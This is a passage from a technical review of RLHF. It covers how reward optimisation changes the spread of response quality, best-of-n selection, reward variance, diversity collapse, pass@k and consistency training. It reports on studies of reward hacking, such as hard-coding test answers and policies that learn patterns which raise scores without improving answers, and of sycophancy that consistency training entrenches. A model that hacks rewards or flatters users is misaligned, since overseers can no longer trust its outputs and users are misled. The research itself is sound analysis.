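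When a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, optimisation multiplies the odds of passing by e raised to λ. The table shows one prompt's odds of passing as they quadruple three times.

| Pass rate | Variance | Third central moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| 0.94 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

If a policy usually fails, improving it makes its results less predictable until it passes half the time, and more predictable after that. The same amount of training can therefore make answers to an easy question more uniform in quality and answers to a hard one less uniform.

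Spread can also keep growing. In creative writing, most attempts might be ordinary and a few brilliant. An exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high scores, can model this. If its mean and standard deviation start at 1, both double at λ = 0.5, while the share of responses scoring below 0.5 falls from 39% to 22%.

In all these cases there are fewer bad answers, whatever happens to the variance. Gans (2026) proves this in general in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. For any threshold, the optimised policy produces a response below it no more often than the reference policy does, a property called first-order stochastic dominance. This is because responses below the threshold have a lower average weight e^{λr} than responses overall, so their share can't rise. The property also holds when responses to many prompts are pooled. It follows that the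 average of any payoff that never decreases with quality is at least as high after training. Variance can still rise when good responses get better.

Gans's lemma assumes that the score equals quality. Without this assumption, dominance still holds for the score, so optimisation raises the distribution of scores even if the reward model only counts words.

### When the score is only partly quality

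To see what happens without that assumption, Gans writes the reward as a weighted mixture of quality q and a spurious feature s, with weight α on quality. Optimisation then multiplies the probability of each quality level by

$$e^{\lambda\alpha q}\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(1-\alpha)s}\mid q\big]$$

where the second factor is an average over the reference policy's responses of that quality. If the spurious feature is unrelated to quality, this factor is the same at every level and makes no difference. If poor responses have more of the feature, it favours them, and when it outweighs the first factor, training lowers quality while raising the score.

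Errors that are independent of quality and have no heavy tail therefore don't reduce the gain in quality at a given λ, but they do increase the KL divergence. Suppose the score is quality plus an independent error, both normal with a standard deviation of 1. At λ = 1, average quality rises by 1, as it would if the reward model made no errors. The average score rises by 2, and the KL divergence is 1 instead of 0.5. A developer who fixes the divergence at 0.5 therefore gets a gain in quality of only 0.71 instead of 1.

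The effect on spread is easiest to see with best-of-n. Suppose score and quality are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.6. If a developer draws ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the kept scores have a mean of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 0.59, which is 41% lower. For quality, write ρ for the correlation:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality after})=\rho^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{score after})+(1-\rho^2)$$

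When ρ is 0.6 and the score's variance is 0.34, the variance of quality is 0.76 and its standard deviation is 0.87, only 13% lower than before selection. The drop is small because selecting on the score doesn't change the part of quality that the score misses, which accounts for 0.64 of the variance. Even if every kept response had the same score, the standard deviation of quality would fall by only 20%.

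| Correlation between score and quality | Fall in the standard deviation of quality, best of 10 | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 5% |

The difference is clearest at the bottom of the distribution. Before selection, 15.9% of responses lie below −1 on either measure. After selection, a score that low occurs about once in 100 million responses, because all ten candidates would have to score that low. But quality is still below −1 in about 1.3% of responses. Best-of-10 has cut the rate of bad answers twelvefold, but someone looking only at a plot of scores would think it had eliminated them.

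A correlation of 0.6 may be too high, since *Poolwise* found a weaker correlation between scores and human ratings for responses to the same prompt. But human ratings are noisy too, so scores may correlate more strongly with true quality than with those ratings.

The spread of quality also depends on the method of optimisation. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 from the reference policy. The KL-penalised optimum with the same divergence raises the mean score slightly more, by 1.67, but doesn't narrow the spread of scores. It raises average quality by 1.00, compared with 0.92 under best-of-10. However, 2.2% of its responses have quality below −1, against 1.3% under best-of-10. A developer who mainly wants to avoid bad answers might reasonably prefer best-of-10.

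### The Llama 2 plot

Exact optimisation raises the distribution of scores whether or not quality improves, so the rightward shift in Meta's plot of its own reward-model scores is only weak evidence that bad answers disappeared. Meta refitted its reward model between rounds, so the model that produced the scores can't have been the training target for every version in the plot. But Meta's reward models shared much of their training data, and they probably shared many errors too.

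Meta's training method could also have narrowed the spread of scores more than the spread of quality. In the earlier rounds, the team fine-tuned only on the highest-scoring samples. This teaches the policy to imitate best-of-n, so the policy would also inherit best-of-n's narrower spread of scores.

Pooling results across prompts can make the spread of quality look noticeably narrower even when a user who repeats a request sees nearly as much variation as before. In a hypothetical test set where half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.2 and half have 0.8, training that multiplies the odds of passing by four on every prompt raises the pass rates to 0.5 and 0.94. The variance of the pooled results falls from 0.250 to 0.201, but most of that decline comes from the narrower gap between the two groups of prompts. The average variance within a prompt only falls from 0.160 to 0.153.

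Meta's team checked the reward model against human grades and other judges, and also measured bad answers more directly. People who tried to provoke the 7-billion-parameter model into unsafe responses initially found 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour, but only 0.45 after several rounds of refinement. An automatic classifier labelled 24.6% of the 70-billion-parameter pretrained model's outputs on a toxicity benchmark as toxic, compared with 0.01% of the final chat model's. Neither measure uses the reward model's score, and both count failures, so they support the claim that bad answers became rarer. They can't show how much of the change was due to RLHF, because the final models had also gone through supervised safety training. Both measures also concern safety, where annotators agreed much more than they did about helpfulness.

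People compared the helpfulness of the largest Llama 2 chat model with that of ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, and judged the Llama 2 model better 36% of the time and equal 31.5% of the time. This is evidence about typical quality relative to a competitor. The Llama 2 paper makes a good case that answers improved and a fair one that unsafe answers became rarer, but it doesn't establish that the quality of repeated answers to the same prompt became more consistent.

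### Why training needs the spread it removes

If the mean score rises at a rate equal to the variance, optimisation must slow down as the responses to a prompt become more alike in score. Meta's team also used the spread of scores to estimate how much fine-tuning on the best response could gain. It plotted the highest and median scores among up to 100 responses per prompt and took the gap between them as the potential gain, which is zero where all the responses score the same.

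Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show how this affects policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, which adjust the policy's weights in the direction that raises the expected score. "Reward variance" is the variance of the score over the current policy's responses to a prompt. The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

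$$\Big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the rise in true quality as well as the rise in the score. Low variance makes the objective nearly flat around the current policy. Razin and colleagues also prove that the objective can't suddenly become steep after a few steps, because its higher derivatives are small too.

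An accurate reward model can still give scores too close together to train a policy quickly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gave four poems scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 could rank them perfectly and still give the policy almost no signal to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. They also prove that training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it gives a single good response a much higher score than the rest. Accuracy still matters, because accurate reward models usually allow less reward hacking, and a perfectly accurate one is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

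In the main experiment, ArmoRM supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. The researchers trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses rather than from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by other models. They also made a flattened version of ArmoRM that ranked responses in the same order but gave them scores that were closer together. They then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on each reward.

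| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

True reward rose much more slowly with the flattened version than with the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, some trained reward models raised true reward more than ArmoRM did, although ArmoRM's scores defined true reward. Their advantage faded with longer training, because true reward levelled off sooner with them and sometimes fell.

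After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in training reward and 0.83 with the rise in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in true reward, while the average of variance and accuracy had the highest, 0.94. These figures appear to rest on only six reward models, so a 95% interval for the 0.83 would run from about 0.07 to 0.98. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses also rise together among the five trained reward models, and only the flattened ArmoRM separates them. The experiment is good evidence that extreme flatness is harmful, but weaker evidence about the modest differences between ordinary reward models.

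Prompt offsets may account for part of the result. Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on a common scale before training. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar step, dividing scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. If Razin and colleagues did the same, ArmoRM's reward variance of 0.256 means that about three-quarters of the variance in its scores lies between prompts, where the policy can't learn from it. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation would then have shrunk the useful differences within prompts. GRPO would undo this shrinkage because it divides by the standard deviation within each prompt.

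### A reward model that goes flat

Reward variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward model. A reward model trained on clumsy poems may distinguish complete poems from unfinished ones but give all polished poems nearly the same score. An early policy that writes both complete and unfinished poems would learn quickly from it, while a later policy that always finishes its poems would learn hardly anything. A frozen reward model can therefore give reproducible scores and still stop working as a training target because the policy has improved.

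Razin and colleagues prove a version of this with two reward models that each reward a different good response. Training with either model is fast for policies that sometimes produce the response it rewards and arbitrarily slow for policies that almost never do, even though both groups of policies start with the same average quality.

The experiments used four public reward models, whose scores on the RewardBench benchmark ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it raised its score the most, but it was too inaccurate for true reward to improve as much. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the best either. A developer therefore needs to check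 accuracy and variance on responses from the policy that will be trained, and to repeat the check as that policy changes.

### Raising the variance, or choosing prompts by it

Yang and colleagues try to speed up training by changing the rewards. For each group of responses, their method, GRPOVI, chooses new rewards with the greatest possible variance. The new rewards must keep the same average, stay within fixed limits, and never score a response below one it previously outscored. The resulting rewards take at most three distinct values: the upper limit, the lower limit, and one value in between.

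For the four poems, with limits of −3 and 3 and equal probabilities, the scores 2, 1, 0 and −3 become 3, 3, −3 and −3. The variance rises from 3.5 to 9. No pair has reversed order, but two pairs are now tied. The charming poem with two swapped elements gets the same reward as the best one, and the correct poem without rhyme gets the same reward as the one that drifts into prose.

Yang and colleagues trained Pythia policies with two public reward models, four times for each method. ArmoRM again supplied the true reward, which was higher with GRPOVI than with ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. The theory of reward variance doesn't fully explain this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the advantages a variance of 1 under either method. For the poems, GRPOVI changes the advantages from 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60 to 1, 1, −1 and −1. Any benefit must come from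 this new pattern, perhaps because one very low score no longer dominates the group.

Another approach is to leave the scores unchanged and train on prompts where responses differ. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. They generate five responses to each prompt and use a reward model to estimate the probability that each response would beat each of the others. They call the variance of these probabilities preference variance. It ranges from 0, when both responses in every pair are equally likely to win, to 0.25, when every outcome is certain. They prove that the size of a prompt's training update is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance.

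In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different halves of UltraFeedback and had a language model compare its answers with a baseline's, adjusting for length. The win rate was 36.2% for the half with the highest preference variance, 34.9% for a random half and 34.8% for the half with the lowest variance. With prompts from the Chatbot Arena website, the win rates were 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%, respectively.

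In a more practical test, Guo and colleagues used UltraFeedback's original preference labels and trained on only the 10% of prompts with the highest variance. The length-adjusted win rate was 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Without the adjustment, it was 37.0%, compared with 36.5% for the best checkpoint from the full dataset. They call this 0.5-point difference significant, but the benchmark has only 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. It is safer to conclude that a tenth of the prompts did about as well as all of them, which would still save a lot of annotation.

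Choosing prompts this way works against consistency, because preference variance is low both when all the responses are good and when all of them are bad in the same way. If a policy always swaps nitrogen and oxygen in its poems, the poems may differ little in score, and the method will discard the prompt. Training would then concentrate on prompts where the policy sometimes succeeds, and responses to prompts where it always fails would not improve. Those prompts may need a human-written example or a stronger model's answer, since reweighting the policy's own responses can't help when none of them is right.

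### How real runs differ from the optimum

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that PPO only approximately maximises the KL-penalised objective. PPO works from sampled responses, estimates how much each token contributed to a response's score, and uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

Most runs also stop long before they reach the optimum. Meta used a β of 0.01 for its smaller models. At that value, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 22,000 if the first response's whitened reward is 0.1 higher, so it would give the same few answers to a prompt almost every time. Meta trained for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so the length of training probably limited the policy more than β did.

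When a run stops early, the result depends on the path training has taken. In the simplified setting with one adjustable number per response, the exact optima for increasing λ form a path along which each number changes at a rate of r − m. Ordinary policy gradient changes it at a rate of π(y)(r − m), where π(y) is the response's current probability. The number for a bad answer that appears 1% of the time therefore changes only one twenty-fifth as fast as the number for an equally bad answer that appears 25% of the time. Natural policy gradient would follow the path of exact optima, but Razin and colleagues note that it is impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters.

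Sampling makes rare failures even harder to remove. If a bad answer appears once in 1,000 responses, a group of eight will contain it less than 1% of the time. Real networks share weights between responses, so a policy can learn to avoid a rare mistake from similar mistakes that are more common. But a rare mistake that resembles nothing else may survive training, even if the reward model would have given it a very low score.

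GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which takes the policy further from the optimum. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, notes that this division biases the estimated gradient. In effect, each prompt gets its own λ, which is larger where scores are close together and smaller where they are far apart. The variance formula still describes the direction of change on a single prompt, but prompts no longer move along their paths at comparable speeds.

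Many developers also update the reference policy during training. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the probabilities by e^{r/β} again, so K rounds with the same reward model are equivalent to one round with β divided by K. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) calls this accumulated tilting and warns that it makes policies more and more peaked and can lead to reward hacking. If the developer refits the reward model between rounds, the exponent sums the different models' scores, so the result resembles training against an averaged ensemble with a smaller β.

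Real runs don't fully follow this equivalence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference policy with lowering β. The reward model's score behaved as the formula predicts, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets. So two runs with the same ideal optimum and similar scores can produce responses of different quality.

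## Even quality and sameness of content

Optimisation often makes a policy's responses more alike, which is easy to mistake for making them more even in quality. Suppose a student asks which element has atomic number 7. The policy correctly answers nitrogen 60% of the time and otherwise says oxygen. The table compares this policy with two that training might produce.

| Policy | Says nitrogen | Says oxygen | Effective number of answers | Variance of correctness |
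|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 1.96 | 0.24 |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The effective number of answers accounts for how common each answer is, so two equally common answers count as 2. This measure and the variance are the same for a policy that is always right and one that always gives the same wrong answer, because both are perfectly consistent. A modest error in the reward model is enough to produce the consistently wrong policy. If the reward model wrongly scores "oxygen" 1 point higher than "nitrogen" and β is 0.2, the ideal policy answers "oxygen" 99% of the time.

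### What the measures of sameness count

Token entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. If it gives each possible token w a probability p(w), the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution, measured in nats, is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. Researchers usually average it over all the tokens in a response.

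Self-BLEU compares several responses to one prompt and measures how many short word sequences each shares with the others, so a higher value means more repetition. Embedding similarity uses a second model to turn each response into a vector, then takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The most direct method is to group responses that give the same answer and count the groups. The effective number in the table is e raised to the entropy of the answers' shares.

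None of these metrics captures quality. Swapping nitrogen and oxygen in a poem about the first ten elements makes the poem wrong, but it changes only two words, so Self-BLEU and embedding similarity barely move. If another poet rewrites the whole poem correctly, Self-BLEU falls sharply even though the quality is the same. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, note that random tokens are useless even though they are as diverse as text can be.

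The measures can also give conflicting results. A policy that picks at random among twenty memorised poems, each with a different first word, has an entropy of 3.0 at that word and 0 afterwards. The average over 60 tokens is 0.05, which looks like near-total repetition even though the policy produces twenty different poems. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs differently.

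### Sameness before and after RLHF

Meta's Llama 2 team sampled 25 responses to each of twenty creative and factual prompts at 15 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and used Self-BLEU to measure how much their wording overlapped. Temperature divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. On creative prompts, higher temperatures increased variety about as much in the RLHF versions as in the supervised model. On factual prompts, they increased variety less with each RLHF version, and the models kept giving the same answer.

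Temperature has less effect once training has made one token much more likely than the others. A token with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour has a probability of 90% at temperature 1 and 81% at 1.5. If training raises the odds to 999 to 1, the same change in temperature lowers the probability only from 99.9% to 99%.

For a question with one right answer, such as the capital of France, users want this loss of diversity. But Self-BLEU doesn't measure correctness, so it doesn't show that the factual answers became more accurate. The sample of twenty prompts is also small.

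*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. RLHF did better on prompts unlike those in training, and its advantage grew as the prompts became less familiar. It also made responses less diverse on several measures. Summaries, for example, became more alike in both wording and embeddings.

Even quality and sameness of content can also diverge within a single project. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe RLHF at ByteDance with rewards from a generative reward model and automatic checkers. The entropy of responses fell continuously. Test scores in their first large run rose until about step 3,500, then declined as the policy learned patterns that earned reward without improving the answers. The entropy trend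 alone would not have shown whether the model was getting better or worse.

Models can lose most of their diversity before reinforcement learning begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. One line lost most of its diversity in the first stage and the other in the second. Reinforcement learning then increased the first line's diversity on most tasks, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the second line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. A third model, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, kept a median of 94% of the base's diversity. Comparing a finished chat model with its base therefore reveals little about the effect of RLHF itself.

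### How equally good answers disappear

In theory, RLHF could remove bad answers without changing the mix of good ones, because the ideal KL-penalised policy preserves the relative odds of two responses with equal scores. But reward models rarely give equal scores, even to equally good poems. With a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.01, as in Meta's smaller models, a meaningless score difference of 0.03 would multiply the odds by 20.

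In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of such differences. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less well among responses that people rated about equally. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because noise makes up more of the variation when real differences are small. But training uses the scores either way, so the policy will learn to prefer some good answers to others that are about as good.

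Variety can disappear even when every response is scored correctly. Suppose a policy solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. A checker gives both solutions a score of 1. In the simplified setting with one adjustable number per response, ordinary policy gradient pushes the algebra solution up three times as fast because the policy writes it three times as often. By the time 99% of answers are right, 95% use algebra and 4% use geometry. The ideal policy with the same success rate would use algebra 74% of the time and geometry 25%, so the loss of variety did not improve accuracy.

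### Variety among usable answers

A fall in diversity matters less if most of the lost responses were bad. Shypula and colleagues therefore measure diversity only among responses that meet a quality threshold. Their main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and treated two programs as the same if their outputs matched.

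Shypula and colleagues found that models tuned on preferences usually looked less diverse on measures that ignore quality, but more diverse on this measure. For example, a base model might write 20 programs, of which five work and all five differ, while a tuned model writes 20, of which 18 work but only nine are distinct. The tuned model's working programs repeat one another more, but the user gets nine usable ideas instead of five. However, a program that runs may still be poor.

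Their pairwise score also counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that writes the same program every time but gets it wrong half the time would score about 0.5, while a model that always writes it correctly would score 0. Their simpler count of distinct valid programs avoids this problem.

### Whether models all write the same thing

Sameness is hardest to defend in responses to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues, who call this sameness an "artificial hivemind", sampled 50 responses from 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to one request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

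The original study uses random pairs of responses as a reference, which have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same prompt will be much more similar than that because they share a topic and a format. They looked at pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggested.

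Labelling the content directly shows the repetition more clearly. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses used a river, though time was among the least varied of their twelve topics. More imaginative instructions lowered the share of the most common idea across topics from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labelling model could classify. The models could evidently produce other metaphors but seldom did so by default.

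Nobody knows how many people would also choose a river. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Neither study compares the same models before and after RLHF, so the results don't show how much RLHF contributed.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new answers

If training concentrates probability on answers the model could already give, it makes the model more reliable without extending what it can do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems, with a program checking each answer.

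The trained models did better on pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds. But the original models overtook them as k grew on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

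A histogram of success rates on individual problems shows how both can happen. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had low rates, and more had a rate of exactly zero. If a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, it will almost certainly solve both at least once in 256 attempts. If training moves those rates to 100% and 0%, pass@1 rises from 32.5% to 50%, and pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The answers to each problem are then even in quality, because the model always solves the first problem and never solves the second.

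Yue and colleagues checked several other explanations. Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The original model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, but this recovered only a little of the loss. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy near its starting point.

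The strongest reply is that the total hides real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from how little pass@256 can gain from most updates. If a problem's success rate is p, a small improvement in it raises pass@k in proportion to

$$k\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

At a success rate of one in eight, the chance of failing all 256 attempts is practically zero. Further training on a problem that the policy solves even once in eight training attempts can therefore add little to pass@256, but it still narrows the policy. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

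The same run solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it lost more problems than it gained. Sampling luck may explain some of these gains, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Such updates can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers.

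Chen and colleagues' full method gives the most weight to problems with few or no successes. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%. On the 2025 AIME competition, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. They show convincingly that the loss of coverage is avoidable, but their evidence that coverage can grow is weaker.

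Another reply concerns what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex solutions by making simpler steps more reliable. If a solution needs ten independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it will finish about six times in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. The model could already do each step, but users would almost never have seen the complete solution. Whether this is concentration or a new ability depends partly on definition, because a language model gives almost every text some probability, however small.

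The evidence published in November 2026 is mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed which answers a model gave without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter model while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls this result decisive, but on a test of 30 problems the fall would amount to one problem. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning hard problems can extend what a model solves, but that the model forgets easier ones in the process.

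None of these methods can reinforce a success the policy never has. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this limitation. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position, in which training mostly sharpens performance where the model already succeeds but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. This position fits the results better than either extreme. Most of the detailed experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't set a limit on what longer training of larger models can achieve.

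### What carries over to learned rewards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rewards that a program computes by checking the answer. The sampling argument should carry over to learned reward models, because the policy still learns only from responses it generates, and training still reinforces common good answers faster than rare ones. At ByteDance, Shen, Liu and colleagues found that RLHF did only about as well as sampling five responses from the supervised model and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest. That is what one would expect if RLHF mainly makes the supervised model's good answers more likely, though similar average performance doesn't prove that the answers are the same.

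Concentrating the policy on highly rewarded answers helps less reliably when the rewards come from a reward model than when they come from a program that checks answers. A program that compares final numbers seldom accepts a wrong one, so this concentration raises accuracy. But if a reward model overrates a charming poem with two elements swapped, training will concentrate the policy on a mistake.

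How much a loss of variety matters also depends on the use. Pass@256 matters when a program can pick out the one correct answer among 256. Someone who asks for a poem will read one or two, and is better off with a policy that nearly always writes a good one, even if it no longer writes the rare exceptional one. Reduced variety hurts more when someone wants twenty ideas for a story.

### Training for consistency directly

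Developers can also train a model to answer more consistently without giving it the correct answers. Suppose a model answers each question 15 times and is then trained on its majority answer. If it answers one question correctly 60% of the time, the majority answer will be right 79% of the time. If it answers another correctly 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, the majority answer will be right only 21% of the time. Training makes the answers to both questions more uniform, but it makes the answers to the second less accurate.

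Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what such training does to models with known faults. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults. They then applied seven consistency methods, in 602 runs, and measured whether the fault became more or less common. Most of the methods fine-tune the model on its own outputs, such as the most confident of three answers or an answer it has revised. Two instead train it to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. The last column below gives the average change for one of these two, which makes the model's internal activations match across the two versions of the prompt.

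| Fault | Runs in which the fault became rarer | Change when activations must match |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as hard-coding the answers to tests | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow examples | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy, agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% | +18.8 points |

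In the sycophancy test, a user says that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 and asks whether that is right. The correct answer is 6, but the model has learned to confirm whatever the user says. Because its responses to such questions consistently praise and agree with the user, training on them strengthens the sycophancy. Reward hacking, by contrast, took many different forms, and Africa and Mani suggest that it was easier to remove because it was less stable.

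This explanation is incomplete, because much of the apparent benefit of consistency training comes from training on self-generated text. In their control experiment, fine-tuning a model on one of its own ordinary answers per prompt, with no selection or comparison, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. The control didn't increase sycophancy, but several of the methods that select or revise answers did.

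The percentages also count a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and the significance tests treat runs as independent although many share a model and a method. All the faults were artificial. In the Llama 3.1 comparison, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the base models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani take this as a sign that RLHF gives some protection.

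Using a learned reward model to select the responses for fine-tuning didn't remove the danger. Again, reward hacking and emergent misalignment became rarer and sycophancy became more common.

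## How to measure consistency

Measuring consistency has to start from grades, because similar responses can all be good or all be bad. It also takes several responses to each prompt and several judgements of each response. If a policy writes one bad poem about the elements, we can't tell whether it always fails at this request or failed once. A low grade from a single judge may mean that the poem is bad or that the judge is harsh.

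### Splitting a rating into parts

Let y_ijk be the rating that judge k gives to response j to prompt i. A simple model treats it as a sum:

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+p_i+r_{ij}+h_k+e_{ijk}$$

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The prompt term p_i is how far a prompt's average quality is above or below μ, and the response term r_ij is how far one response is above or below its prompt's average. The term h_k is the judge's general harshness or generosity, and e_ijk is everything else the judge adds to the rating, such as error from a careless reading. The variance of p_i is the between-prompt variance σ²_P, the variance of r_ij is the within-prompt variance σ²_R, and the variance of e_ijk is the judge noise σ²_E.

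Subtracting each judge's average rating removes the harshness term if the same judges rate every response. If different judges rate different responses, a harsh judge lowers only some of the ratings, so harshness becomes part of the noise.

With J responses per prompt and K judgements per response, three variances computed from the ratings are enough to separate the rest.

| Variance computed from the ratings | Quantity it estimates |
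|---|---|
| Between judgements of the same response | σ²_E |
| Between the average ratings of responses to the same prompt | σ²_R + σ²_E/K |
| Between the averages of different prompts | σ²_P + σ²_R/J + σ²_E/(JK) |

Suppose there are five responses per prompt and two judges, and the three variances are 0.6, 1.3 and 2.26. The within-prompt variance is 1.3 − 0.6/2 = 1.0, and the between-prompt variance is 2.26 − 1.3/5 = 2.0.

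Two details matter when there are few responses per prompt. A variance computed from J responses needs the divisor J − 1, since with two responses, dividing by 2 instead of 1 would halve the estimate. The evaluator should also average the variances over all prompts before subtracting the noise. Subtracting it prompt by prompt gives some negative results, and replacing those with zero would make the average too high.

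### The intraclass correlation

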